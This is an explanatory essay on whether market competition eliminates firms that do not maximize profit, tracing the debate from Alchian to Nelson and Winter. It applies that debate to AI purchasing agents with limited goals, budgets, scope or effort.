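# Does market competition eliminate firms that do not maximize profit, and would it eliminate limited AI agents?

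## What a market selection argument claims, and what it would mean for AI agents

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit, so that markets end up behaving as if every firm did. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman are its best-known early sources, and economists have used it since the 1950s to defend models in which firms calculate far better than most real managers can. The reasoning extends easily to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a price, with little supervision. If competition removes firms that settle for less than the maximum profit, perhaps it also removes AI agents whose owners have set them to do the same.

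Suppose two kitchen cabinet makers, Alder and Birch, each use an AI agent to buy hinges. Alder tells its agent to accept the first offer at or below $1.00 a hinge, spend no more than $20,000 a quarter, and buy only from approved suppliers. Birch tells its agent to get the lowest price it can from any supplier. Birch pays 96 cents a hinge on average, and Alder pays $1.00. Does competition drive out Alder, Alder's agent, or neither?

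Agents like Alder's are already on sale. Pactum's *Capture savings*, a sales page for negotiating software, describes agents that take "the ask and the limits" from the customer once and then bargain on their own with every supplier in scope.

Alder appears to be at a disadvantage, because it forgoes four cents a hinge every quarter and Birch can put that money into machines or lower prices. Over time, what matters is the growth gap, the difference between the growth rates of two types of firm. If Birch grows 5 percent a year and Alder 4, Alder shrinks relative to Birch by a little under 1 percent a year for as long as the gap lasts.

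But a different instruction may not produce a different price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Each agent had $100 to spend and closed deals without consulting its owner. Some owners asked for friendliness, others for hard bargaining and lowball offers. The aggressive buyers paid no less. The aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named beforehand, and the remainder was not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A pilot among colleagues is weak evidence about corporate purchasing, and "negotiate hard" is an instruction about how to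 bargain, not when to stop. Still, competition can act on a firm's instructions only insofar as they change what its agent earns.

### Maximizers, satisficers and bounded agents

A profit maximizer is a firm whose decision rule yields the highest profit available to it, even if no one in the firm intends to maximize anything. Under uncertainty no rule guarantees the highest profit, so the usual substitute is the highest expected discounted payout to the owners. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) uses the expected sum of discounted dividends. A satisficer, by contrast, stops searching once its result reaches a set level.

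Here, a bounded agent is an AI agent whose designers or users have limited its goal, resources, scope or effort, so that it forgoes some available gains. A limit on the goal makes the agent a satisficer, like the one that stops at a $1.00 hinge. A limit on resources caps the money or computing power it can use. A limit on scope restricts what it may do and with whom. Examples are Alder's approved list and a rule that a person must sign every contract. A limit on effort caps the search, say at five suppliers or ten rounds of haggling.

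The part of the definition about forgone gains matters because a limit doesn't always reduce profit. If Alder never needs more than $15,000 of hinges in a quarter, its $20,000 ceiling costs it nothing and gives its rivals no advantage. Stopping early can even maximize profit. If another hour of search costs $50 in computing fees and would save $20 on hinges, a profit-maximizing firm tells its agent to stop. So a profit-maximizing firm can run an agent that passes up gains, and under the selection argument, competition threatens a bound only where the bound costs the firm more than it saves.

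How much money a limitation costs an agent depends partly on how rewards rise with performance. Convex returns are rewards that rise more than proportionally with performance, so that a small lead earns a large premium. For example, agents that score 98, 99 and 100 might earn $1 million, $2 million and $20 million. Selling hinges does not have convex returns, but bidding for a single large contract could. Whether such steep rewards make selection favor better agents more strongly or only make it more random is a separate question.

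### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles that biologists treat as the standard requirements for selection: individuals in a population differ; the different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Economists can borrow these principles because they are stated without reference to genes.

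In the hinge market, variation is the difference between the two agents. Selection is the difference in what happens to the firms that own them, as the one that does worse shrinks or exits. Some biologists use "selection" for the whole repeated cycle, including inheritance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains, but here it means only this difference in outcomes. Heredity is the degree to which successors and imitators take on the behaviour of a successful firm or agent.

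Two processes take the place of heredity in a market, since firms do not have offspring in the ordinary sense. A firm keeps its routines, its regular ways of doing things, as it grows, so a firm that doubles in size makes twice as many purchases by the same routine. Rivals also copy a firm's routines. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explicitly compared imitation to genetic heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

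A market selection argument can assume heredity without stating it. In the formal model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), every firm keeps one decision rule forever, and only the amount of capital each rule controls changes. Real firms, however, replace their software. Suppose that firms with the most profitable agents replace them at every new model release, while firms with mediocre agents leave them running for years. Profitable agents would then win more business, and agents in general would tend to persist, but profitable behaviour need not spread. The philosopher Samir Okasha raised the general form of this objection against Lewontin's principles: a trait can be linked to success on average, and offspring can resemble their parents on average, even if the offspring of the most successful individuals do not resemble them.

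Selection is also limited by the variation available. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that it works only on behaviour present in the economy, so if no firm maximizes profit, no maximizer can win. Likewise, if every buyer in a market runs a capped agent, selection favours the best of the capped agents.

### Selection is not adaptation

Alder might never shrink, because its purchasing manager might notice the expensive hinges and change the agent's instructions. This is adaptation, in which the losing firm changes its behaviour, whereas under selection it keeps its behaviour and shrinks. Both can change the average agent in a market in the same way, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside.

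Alchian contrasted an environment that adopts its survivors with individuals that adapt to their environment. In one of his examples, wages rise and every businessman tells an economist that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the others, and more of them survive. The average ratio of labour to capital among surviving firms falls, although no firm has changed anything. Similarly, even if every company in a survey said it had not loosened its AI agent's limits in five years, the average agent could have become less limited because companies with tight limits had lost market share.

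*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulates selection without adaptation. Twenty AI agents solved arithmetic problems for pay. They all used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each task. No agent had any memory, received any feedback or knew the payment rule, so none could adapt. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Accuracy rose in a market that fined wrong answers and collapsed in one that charged for the length of the output.

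A firm can adapt to a problem only if someone notices it, and that doesn't always happen. In Project Deal, 28 people had the weaker model in one run of the market and the stronger model in another. When Anthropic asked them to rank the bundles of deals, 11 preferred the one the weaker model had got them. A firm in that position has no reason to change its agent, but its profits still suffer, so selection can work on losses that nobody has detected.

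Whether adaptation or selection dominates depends on how hard it is for a firm to change. Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, argued that strong inertia in organizations calls for models of competition and selection, in place of the then dominant view that organizations adapt. *Organizational Ecology*, a short account of the theory that grew from their work, goes further and associates superior performance with inertia rather than change. The theory fits steel mills better than prompts, because someone at Alder can delete one sentence from the agent's instructions in a minute. If the limits are that easy to change, firms would probably adapt long before any went bankrupt. Limits in supplier contracts, audit rules or the trained model itself are harder to change.

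### Two claims inside the hypothesis

Blume and Easley (2002) divide the market selection hypothesis into two claims. The first is that market forces select against firms that do not maximize profit. The second is that conventional equilibrium theory, which assumes a population of maximizers, then describes how the market behaves in the long run. For AI agents, the corresponding claims would be that bounded agents disappear and that prices and contracts end up the same as if nobody had ever deployed a bounded agent.

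There are two accounts of how competition eliminates non-maximizers. In one, firms finance themselves from retained earnings, the profit they keep and use to expand, and the maximizers' retained earnings grow fastest. In the other, investors see which firms are profitable and withhold money from the rest. If Alder has no outside finance, overpaying for hinges directly reduces its growth the next year, but if investors wrongly believe in it, it can go on overpaying for as long as their money lasts.

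Even if every non-maximizer disappears, the claim about equilibrium does not follow. As capital moves between firms, output and prices change, and the ranking of firms by profit can change too. Blume and Easley construct economies in which only maximizers keep any capital in the long run, yet prices continue to cycle. Tjalling Koopmans objected to the inference on other grounds in 1957. He argued that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, economists should postulate the selection process itself rather than the maximization it implies in certain circumstances.

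In one simulated market, competition eliminated most firms but left a price far above the one that a standard competitive model predicts. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) had five AI-run firms sell a single good for 365 simulated days to consumers who bought from the cheapest firm they could see. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut one another until prices fell below unit cost, and most went bankrupt (a bankruptcy rate of 0.87). The survivor, now a monopolist, raised its price to 3.42 times unit cost. The simulation did not have maximizers compete with satisficers, so it provides no evidence about which would survive longer.

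### Developers, deployers and configurations

Biologists have long disagreed about what natural selection selects. *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) traces much of the dispute to four distinct questions that people often confuse. A similar confusion can arise about AI markets, because competition can remove a developer, a deployer or a configuration without removing the others.

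A developer is a company that builds and sells AI models, and it loses business when customers buy elsewhere. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that competition between developers is complicated because an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. One type of agent may collaborate well with copies of itself, while a rival type may do well by exploiting the first. There may then be no single best agent for competition to select, because the agent that does best depends on the current mix.

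A deployer is a firm that uses an agent in its business. Alder, Birch and the simulated firms in *Agent Bazaar* are all deployers. Like other firms, deployers lose by shrinking or going bankrupt.

A configuration is the combination of model, prompt and permissions that makes up a particular agent. It loses when its user replaces it. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the prompt was the part that varied and passed from one agent to the next. Each agent held its own bank balance and could not change its prompt, so the "firm" and the prompt failed together. Outside the laboratory, these are usually separate events. Philosophers of biology distinguish a replicator, which is anything that gets copied, from an interactor, which interacts with its environment as a unit. In a market, the firm is the interactor, but the replicator may be only its prompt, which others can copy.

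If Alder's manager sees what Birch pays for hinges and removes the $1.00 stopping rule, competition has eliminated the limit on Alder's agent, as the hypothesis predicts, even though both firms are still in business. An economist who counted only bankruptcies would miss this. A firm can also fail while the type of limited agent it used survives. Alder might fail because it lost its largest customer, while forty other companies keep using the same capped agent because it is the default setting of a popular product.

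Who can remove a bound depends on where it was built in. According to Hadfield and Koh, a developer shapes an agent through initial training, further rounds of fine-tuning, filters and system prompts, and deployers can often fine-tune a commercial model further. A deployer can simply delete a spending cap written in a prompt. A disposition that the developer trained into the model is much harder for a deployer to remove, and doing so may require fine-tuning it away, changing suppliers, or downloading a model with open weights and modifying that. If enough deployers change suppliers, the developer also comes under competitive pressure and has to either drop the bound or lose those customers.

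## The case that competition leaves only profit maximizers

In 1939 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production. In the textbook theory, a firm instead raises output until one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue, because profit peaks there. By 1946 Richard Lester was arguing that the textbook theory must therefore be wrong, while Fritz Machlup insisted that businessmen do think in its terms. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) traces Alchian's argument to a class in which he was explaining this dispute. Alchian thought both positions irrelevant because, if competition decides which firms last, economists can study the survivors without knowing what any manager was thinking.

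Alchian thought the idea was too obvious for anything but a lecture, but he wrote the article after his colleague Stephen Enke urged him to publish. Many economists have since valued it as a defence of profit maximization, though Alchian's own claim was weaker. Enke in 1951 and Friedman in 1953 made the stronger claim that only maximizers, or firms close to them, survive.

### "Maximize profit" is not an instruction

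Alchian began with a point he took from the economist Gerhard Tintner. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges of different actions overlap. Suppose Birch can buy hinges from a distant supplier and save an average of $15,000 a year, with results ranging from a $40,000 loss to a $70,000 gain. A local supplier would save it $10,000, give or take $2,000. Alchian called it nonsensical to ask which of two such choices maximizes profit. Either supplier could turn out better, so nobody can follow an instruction to pick the more profitable one until the year is over.

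Birch can still prefer one supplier to the other, but then it needs a rule for weighing the average against the risk. Alchian rejected the obvious rule, taking the higher average, because it ignores the spread of outcomes. Later formal models nonetheless use that standard, defining a maximizer by its expected payout.

Alchian's work for RAND, a military research organization, had given him practical reasons for this view. According to Levallois, he tested the formulas that contractors used to predict labour costs on 22 types of Second World War aircraft. For a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were wrong by 25 percent on average. With errors that large, a planner who expects one design to cost 10 percent less than another has little basis for choosing it.

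### Survivors who never maximized

After setting aside maximization as a guide for managers, Alchian argued that the market rewards realized "positive profits, not maximum profits". Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to those results.

He showed how much this can explain without any foresight. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Everyone on the other roads soon runs out of fuel. The remaining travellers were lucky, though an onlooker might call them wise. If someone moves the petrol to a different road, travellers stranded there can drive again, and the traffic pattern changes even though nobody has changed route. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing anything about the drivers.

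The petrol supply only determines which roads a traveller can complete. If two roads had stations and one was 50 miles shorter, travellers on both would arrive, and nothing in the example would eliminate those who took the longer road.

Profit differs from petrol because the amount a firm needs to do well depends on its rivals. Alchian compared competition to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. A firm likewise only has to be better than its actual competitors, not as good as a hypothetical perfect one.

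Long survival also does not show that a firm is good at anything, because it can result from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reported that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

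The mathematics of random walks gives similar numbers. The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is roughly √(2/(πN)). Ten years is about 105 million tosses, so the chance is about 1 in 13,000, and about 78 of the original million pairs would still be playing. The chance falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so about 8 pairs would remain after a thousand years.

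Old pairs are also more likely than young ones to keep playing. Half of all pairs finish at the second toss, but a pair that has lasted ten years has about a 71 percent chance of lasting ten more. Chance alone produces this pattern, though it could be mistaken for learning. For the same reason, we can learn little about a firm's methods from its having lasted a hundred years unless we know how many firms started and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. Alchian added that one might even argue that the economy has fewer old firms than chance would produce.

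### Why Alchian doubted that firms reach the optimum

Alchian used the random cases to isolate the effect of the market itself, not because he believed real managers act at random. He then added two kinds of deliberate behaviour.

One is imitation, in which managers who can't calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms have in common. He explained conventional markups and standard accounting ratios as rules copied from firms that had succeeded. Some managers copy badly and stumble on something better, which others then copy.

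The other is trial and error, about which Alchian was most sceptical. It can lead a firm to its maximum profit only if the firm can tell whether each trial succeeded and every step toward the maximum raises profit. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can crawl to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to climb down first or jump to a rock it can't see.

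Alder could get stuck this way if it moved its agent's stopping price up and down a cent at a time. It might find the best stopping price for the hinges it uses now, but it would not discover that a redesigned cabinet with fewer hinges would save far more, if the redesign loses money in its first year. And if steel prices move in the same month as the stopping price, Alder can't tell which changed its profits. Alchian thought changing conditions usually spoil the comparison in this way. He could not prove that firms fail to meet the two requirements, but he judged the available evidence "overwhelmingly unfavorable".

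Another reason for doubt is that a behaviour can become common only if firms try it. Alchian distinguished the probability that a behaviour is tried from the probability that it survives once tried, and he saw no guarantee that the two go together. Suppose that out of 1,000 firms, ten use the best method and 500 use a mediocre one. If 90 percent of the first group and half of the second survive a recession, nine firms with the best method remain and 250 with the mediocre one. The recession favoured the best method, but an economist who assumed that the typical survivor used it would be badly wrong.

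Alchian thought economists could predict the direction of change, as in his example of rising wages. This is a claim about which of two types of firm does better under new conditions, and it can be true even when both are far from maximum profit. Levallois nevertheless reads the article as ending with industries made up of maximizing firms. Alchian gives that reading some support when he writes that survival conditions "may push" the surviving firms toward an optimum that nobody can know. But his conclusion warns that economists may be going too far if they expect firms to converge on the optimum, which is hard to reconcile with Levallois's reading.

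### How the claim grew stronger

Enke accepted the mechanism but added the condition that firms must actively compete with one another, not operate as isolated monopolies. Under such competition, he argued, only firms that have "almost or completely" optimized their position, by luck or by skill, will survive in the long run. Economists could then predict the behaviour of the whole industry as if every firm knew how to secure the greatest long-run profit.

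A firm that does not maximize profit can still make a profit as long as the price of its product covers its costs. When better firms expand, the price falls, and the weaker firm must improve or lose money. If the price keeps falling until it only just covers the costs of the best possible firm, including a normal return on capital, any firm that falls short of the maximum makes a loss. Alchian's test of positive profit and the textbook test of maximum profit then select the same firms.

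Alchian had considered and rejected this argument in 1950. He wrote that equating the two tests by appealing to perfect competition hid an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption". He and Enke therefore disagree about how intense real competition is. Enke's conclusion also requires that some firm has found the best position, or come close to it, and that such firms can grow enough to supply the market. If the best firm in the industry is mediocre, competition pushes the price down only to that firm's costs.

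In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) took the argument further and used it to defend a different claim, that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions describe real people. He thought asking businessmen how they make decisions was about as useful a test of a theory as asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long.

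Friedman compared firms to an expert billiard player. One could predict the player's shots well by supposing that he solves the equations of motion. He doesn't, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get roughly the same results some other way. Friedman argued that firms in a wide range of circumstances likewise behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. A firm might act from habit or at random, but it prospers and gains resources to expand when its behaviour happens to match a maximizer's. Otherwise it tends to lose resources and can continue only if someone outside adds more.

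Friedman's version differs from Alchian's in what firms are assumed to maximize. Friedman agreed that nobody can deliberately maximize profit in advance under uncertainty, so he referred to expected returns instead, using the term broadly enough to cover several ways of ranking risky choices. That made maximization meaningful again as a description of behaviour.

The larger change is that Alchian expects firms to fail if they make losses, while Friedman expects all firms that do not behave like profit maximizers to fail. But a firm that earns 9 percent on its capital when it could earn 10 is still gaining resources, but more slowly than it could. For it to shrink, competition has to push prices down as Enke described. In his short passage on selection, Friedman refers to a wide range of circumstances but doesn't state the conditions under which this happens. Sidney Winter later set out to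 find what they would have to be.

Friedman rested his case only partly on selection. He gave more weight to the many occasions on which economists had used the maximization hypothesis without seeing its predictions fail, though he admitted that this record was extremely hard to document. Readers still disagree about how much his argument differs from Alchian's. Levallois plays down the difference, whereas the *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary approaches to strategy calls Alchian's version much milder, because in it selection produces relatively superior firms, not optimal ones. Alchian's own text supports the *Introduction*'s reading.

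### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, an economist at Johns Hopkins University later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the argument's analogy with biology in 1952. As Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she accepted analogies that merely make dull writing more vivid, but thought that an analogy meant to explain something requires reason to believe the two processes have enough in common. She thought firms and organisms do not, because people run firms deliberately, usually for profit, and a theory that leaves out their decisions leaves out a main cause of what firms do.

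Firms also lack genes. Alchian named imitation as the counterpart of heredity, but he did not say what inside a firm keeps its behaviour the same from year to year. Levallois lists Penrose among several critics who considered this a serious weakness.

She also worried, on political grounds, that talk of natural selection gives the growth of firms an aura of "naturalness" and even inevitability, and draws attention away from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she quoted a Rockefeller who had called the growth of a large business merely a survival of the fittest. Her worry is a reason to use the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is false.

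Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He said that an earlier draft had contained no biology and that he had added some because readers thought it would help. Penrose answered by quoting the opening of Alchian's article, where he had written that his approach embodied the principles of biological evolution and natural selection. Alchian's later remarks give his reply little support, since at a conference in 1982 he described the article as a simple application of "the well-known evolutionary theory".

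Still, his reply works for part of the argument. The example of the travellers leaving Chicago doesn't depend on genes, because the petrol sorts them in a single round. Purposeful choice doesn't undermine the example either. Alchian had already pointed out that when the future is uncertain, sensible people with the same evidence disagree, so a crowd of careful planners may produce the same spread of actions as a crowd choosing at random.

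The lack of heredity is a bigger problem for Friedman. In his account, maximizing firms gain resources year after year, but this spreads maximizing behaviour only if the firms keep behaving the same way as they grow. A firm that maximizes profit by accident this year may use its profits to expand and then make bad decisions on a larger scale.

### What each version implies for a satisficer

The three versions predict different outcomes for Alder, whose agent accepts any hinge at $1.00 or less. If a large cabinet takes ten hinges, Alder pays 40 cents more per cabinet than Birch. A cabinet that costs Alder $200.00 to make, including a normal return on capital, then costs Birch $199.60.

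In Alchian's version, Alder's survival depends on the rest of the industry. If the other cabinet makers have costs of $201 per cabinet and Birch can supply only a tenth of the market, buyers still need the other firms' cabinets, so the price stays at $201 or above. Alder then makes at least a dollar on each cabinet and survives indefinitely, even if its agent is much lazier than Birch's, as long as its agent is no lazier than most.

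Enke's version removes that protection. Birch expands, or other firms learn to buy as cheaply, until firms with Birch's costs can supply every customer. The price falls to $199.60, and Alder loses 40 cents on each cabinet unless its limits save it at least that much elsewhere. Enke's "almost" leaves room for a satisficer whose target costs it next to nothing, but a firm that loses money on every sale can't count on that exception.

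Friedman also concluded that competition eliminates firms that do not maximize profit, except those kept going by outside money. If Alder makes 50,000 cabinets a year, its limits cost it $20,000 a year. It can keep them as long as an owner or investor is willing to cover that cost, as investors in AI companies might be. Without outside money, it loses the resources it needs to stay in business.

This assumes that Alder's target stays at $1.00. Alder could instead tell its agent to stop searching once it matches the average price its rivals paid last quarter. The agent would still be a satisficer, since it would never look for the lowest price available. But its target would fall whenever its rivals paid less, and if Enke was right about the outcome of competition, the agent would end up paying nearly the same price as a maximizer.

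## The case that selection works on routines and need not reach the maximum

Friedman's account requires firms that maximize profit this year to do so again next year, after they have grown. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what could make them keep maximizing. He wrote down a model of the selection process, which Alchian, Enke and Friedman had described only in words. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, examines the model and concludes that Friedman's result holds in it only under very strict conditions.

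### Rules and actions

Winter distinguished a firm's actions from the rule that produces them. A firm that sets its prices 20 percent above average cost charges $240 for a cabinet that costs $200, and $252 once the cost rises to $210. The firm has changed its price by following the same rule. Profit depends on a firm's actions, but the firm needs a rule to keep behaving well from one year to the next.

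Suppose a thousand cabinet makers each choose at random how many cabinets to build, with a one in ten chance of choosing the most profitable number. About a hundred succeed in the first year and grow. In the second year, they have the same one in ten chance as everyone else. However long this continues, the firms that choose the right number in a given year will have started that year with about a tenth of the industry's capital, so maximizing behaviour is no more common than before, although luck has made some firms large.

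Winter later wrote that without a causal link between the characteristics of one generation and the next, "there could be no natural selection and no evolution". Tokumaru traces the point to Penrose, who had objected that competition can't eliminate badly adapted firms if firms behave at random.

Selection can therefore favour a rule only if some firm follows it, keeps following it long enough to profit from it, and still follows it after expanding. If Alder rewrites its buying agent's instructions every spring, each version has only a year to affect Alder's size. If Alder opens a second factory and the manager there sets up the agent differently, Alder's growth doesn't spread the original instructions.

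### Firms that only look like maximizers

Even stable rules are not enough for Friedman's conclusion. In Winter's model, firms with positive profits reinvest them and grow, and firms with losses shrink. Firms with zero profit, whose revenue just covers all costs including a normal return on capital, stay the same size. The industry comes to rest when every remaining firm earns zero profit. In Tokumaru's illustration of this state, a rule that maximizes profit survives alongside two rules that don't, because all three lead to the same action at the current price.

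Suppose every hinge supplier charges 96 cents. Birch's agent and Alder's both pay 96 cents, although Alder's would have paid up to $1.00. The two firms earn the same profit from their hinges, so selection can't favor either agent. Then a steel shortage raises the price to $1.05. Birch's agent pays it, but Alder's buys nothing and the factory runs out of hinges.

Even then, the shortage eliminates Alder only if it outlasts Alder's savings and nobody edits the agent's instructions in the meantime. Winter thought it quite uncertain whether real changes in conditions are large and lasting enough to remove firms of this kind. Very large and rapid changes don't solve the problem, because they make it hard for any firm to find the most profitable action.

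This is awkward for Friedman because economists mostly use the maximization hypothesis to predict how firms will respond to a change, such as a new tax or a shortage. Alder and Birch stop behaving alike when such a change occurs, and no one could predict that from their identical past profits.

Blume and Easley's summary of the same line of work seems more favorable to Friedman. They say that the retained earnings of profit maximizers grow fastest, so these firms eventually dominate. The two readings are compatible, because maximizers outgrow firms that act differently but grow only as fast as firms that act the same way for other reasons.

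New firms can also keep a poor rule in use, even though selection works against it every year. Suppose a hundred cabinet makers open each year with a poor pricing rule, and a fifth of all the firms using that rule fail each year. Their number settles at 500, where a hundred failures balance a hundred openings, and the rule may still be the most common one in the industry.

In Ulrich Witt's 1986 simulation, the most profitable firms were not the most likely to survive. Tokumaru reports that the profit maximizers had built almost exactly the capacity they expected to need, so unexpected changes in demand hurt them more than adaptive firms that followed rules. How much this counts against Friedman depends on what a maximizer is assumed to know. A firm that knew how much demand might vary would include the value of spare capacity in its calculations. Witt's result is best read as showing the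 risk of maximizing profit against a forecast that may be wrong, which is probably the only way most real firms can maximize.

### Satisficers that search

The firms in these examples keep one rule until they fail, but those in Winter's *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) can change theirs. At the time, economists who doubted profit maximization were mainly managerialists or behaviouralists. Managerialists thought that managers pursue aims of their own, such as increasing the firm's size, while behaviouralists thought that firms follow rules of thumb and revise them when results disappoint. Winter adopted the behaviouralist view and asked whether competition would still bring an industry of such firms to the orthodox equilibrium.

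His firms satisfice, each keeping its routine as long as it meets the firm's profit target and searching for a new one when it doesn't. Profitable firms expand, and their extra output lowers the market price.

In a small example, five cabinet makers use a method that costs $202 per cabinet. They have built too many workshops, and the price has fallen to $201. Each firm wants only to break even, but all five are losing a dollar per cabinet, so they search for a better method. Two exist. One search in a hundred finds the method that costs $200, and the rest find the one that costs $201.

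If any firm finds the $200 method, it makes a dollar on each cabinet and uses the profit to expand. The price drops below $201, the other firms miss their targets, and they search again. Firms that never find the $200 method shrink. The process stops only when the price is $200 and every remaining firm uses the cheapest method. This is the orthodox equilibrium, even though the firms never tried to do more than break even.

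But there is a 95 percent chance (0.99⁵) that all five firms will find the $201 method. Price then equals cost, and every firm stops searching because it has met the target. The industry stays at $201 permanently, though a cheaper method exists.

Firms that keep searching even when their profits are satisfactory, the "innovating remnant" of Winter's title, solve this problem. Suppose one firm in the stuck industry tries a new method every year and goes back to the old one if the new one is worse. Each year it has a 1 percent chance of finding the $200 method. Once it does, it expands, which pushes the price down and forces all the satisfied firms to search too.

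Suppose an industry, wherever it starts, has at least a probability *p* of reaching the orthodox equilibrium within *m* years. The probability that it has not done so after *k* such periods is at most (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls toward zero as *k* grows if *p* is positive. For the five satisfied firms at $201, *p* is zero, but one firm that keeps searching makes it positive. Once the price reaches $200, further searching changes nothing because no better method exists.

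So a market can reach the result that Friedman expected even if almost every firm is a satisficer and the few searchers aren't maximizers. But it takes longer with fewer searchers. With one searcher in the example, the chance that the industry is still stuck after 50 years is about 60 percent. With ten, the average wait is about ten years.

The reasoning also requires the best method to remain the best until somebody finds it. Winter's article ends by discussing Schumpeterian competition, in which firms compete by introducing new products and methods. If new methods appear faster than the industry can adopt old ones, the equilibrium keeps moving and firms may never reach it.

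New firms can take the place of the remnant. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) models an industry in which no firm ever searches or learns. One firm enters each period, whether or not there is any profit to be made. It picks its output at random, keeps to that output for life, and leaves when its accumulated profits turn negative. Luo proved that if firms are small enough relative to the market and entry is cheap enough, after a long enough time the survivors are almost certainly firms that produce very close to their most profitable output. Survivors also need a combination of technology and demand that is close to the best. A firm that produces exactly its own most profitable output will still fail if its technology is too far behind.

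Luo's theorem is the clearest support for Friedman in this literature, but it relies on demanding assumptions. It assumes that every firm's behaviour is perfectly stable, which removes Winter's worry about accidental maximizers, and that every newcomer has some small chance of being nearly ideal, which fills the role of the innovating remnant. It also requires people to keep founding firms in an industry that eventually ruins nearly all of them.

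### Nelson and Winter's model

Richard Nelson and Winter built these ideas into a broader theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which firms run on routines. Tokumaru describes three classes of routines. The first governs daily operations, such as how to order hinges. The second governs investment, such as when to buy another saw. The third, which includes the firm's ways of searching for something better, changes its existing routines. So even research follows routines, though nobody can predict what it will find.

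A routine isn't visible in the behaviour it produces. If Birch orders hinges every March, a rival can't tell whether Birch does so because its stock runs low then or because suppliers offer discounts. The rival can therefore copy the date without copying the routine.

In the model, firms with good returns keep their routines and expand out of retained earnings, while firms with poor returns search for new routines or for ones a rival already uses. Blume and Easley point out that the version in which firms end up behaving like profit maximizers makes the special assumptions that prices are fixed and that every firm has access to the same technology. Under those assumptions, one type of firm is the fittest whatever the others do, and nothing that happens as it grows can reverse its lead.

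When prices are not fixed, a firm's growth can remove its own cost advantage. Suppose one cabinet maker, Birch, uses ten boards and three hours of labour per cabinet, and another, Alder, uses seven boards and five hours. Labour costs $20 an hour. When boards cost $8, a cabinet costs Birch $140 and Alder $156, so Birch expands. As it does, it buys more wood, and the price of boards rises. Above $13.33 a board, Alder makes cabinets for less than Birch. At $14, a cabinet costs Alder $198 and Birch $200, so Alder is now the more profitable firm, although neither has changed its routine.

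Nelson and Winter warned that the profit ranking of decision rules "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions", and they counted this among the less obvious problems in using evolution to defend orthodox theory. Penrose had raised a similar difficulty in 1952, when she argued that economists know too little about how firms and their environment react to each other to predict which firms will survive. Nelson and Winter did not work out what happens when all prices can move, which Blume and Easley later studied.

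Paul Krugman defended the orthodox method against this approach in 1996, arguing, as Tokumaru reports, that maximization and equilibrium are useful fictions for organizing thought and that evolutionary biologists use them too. That is a fair defence of using them to describe where a market might settle. It doesn't help us decide whether satisficers survive, because anyone who models only maximizers has already assumed the answer.

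Selection also acts on whole firms, and a firm has many routines. Winter observed in 1991 that a very good solution to one problem can make up for blunders elsewhere, and that the success of the whole can then lead to "the replication of the blunders". Suppose Alder's designs let it charge $5 more per cabinet, while its hinge limit costs it 40 cents. Alder will outgrow Birch and use the limited agent in every new factory it opens. A rival that copies Alder's whole way of working will copy the limit too.

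### What happens to a satisficer under pressure

Alder can now be a satisficer at two levels. Its agent stops searching when it finds a hinge for $1.00, and its owners leave the agent's instructions alone as long as the firm makes at least 50 cents on each cabinet. A cabinet costs Alder $200, including 40 cents due to the agent's limit. If the price is $201, Alder makes a dollar per cabinet, so its owners have no reason to review the agent.

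When better firms expand and the price falls to $200.30, Alder's profit drops to 30 cents. It is still making money, so under Alchian's test it would survive without changing anything. But its owners are dissatisfied and start to search. They might discover that Birch pays 96 cents for hinges and tell the agent to stop at that price instead. That raises Alder's profit to 70 cents, and their search ends. Alder survives, and its agent is still a satisficer, with a stricter target.

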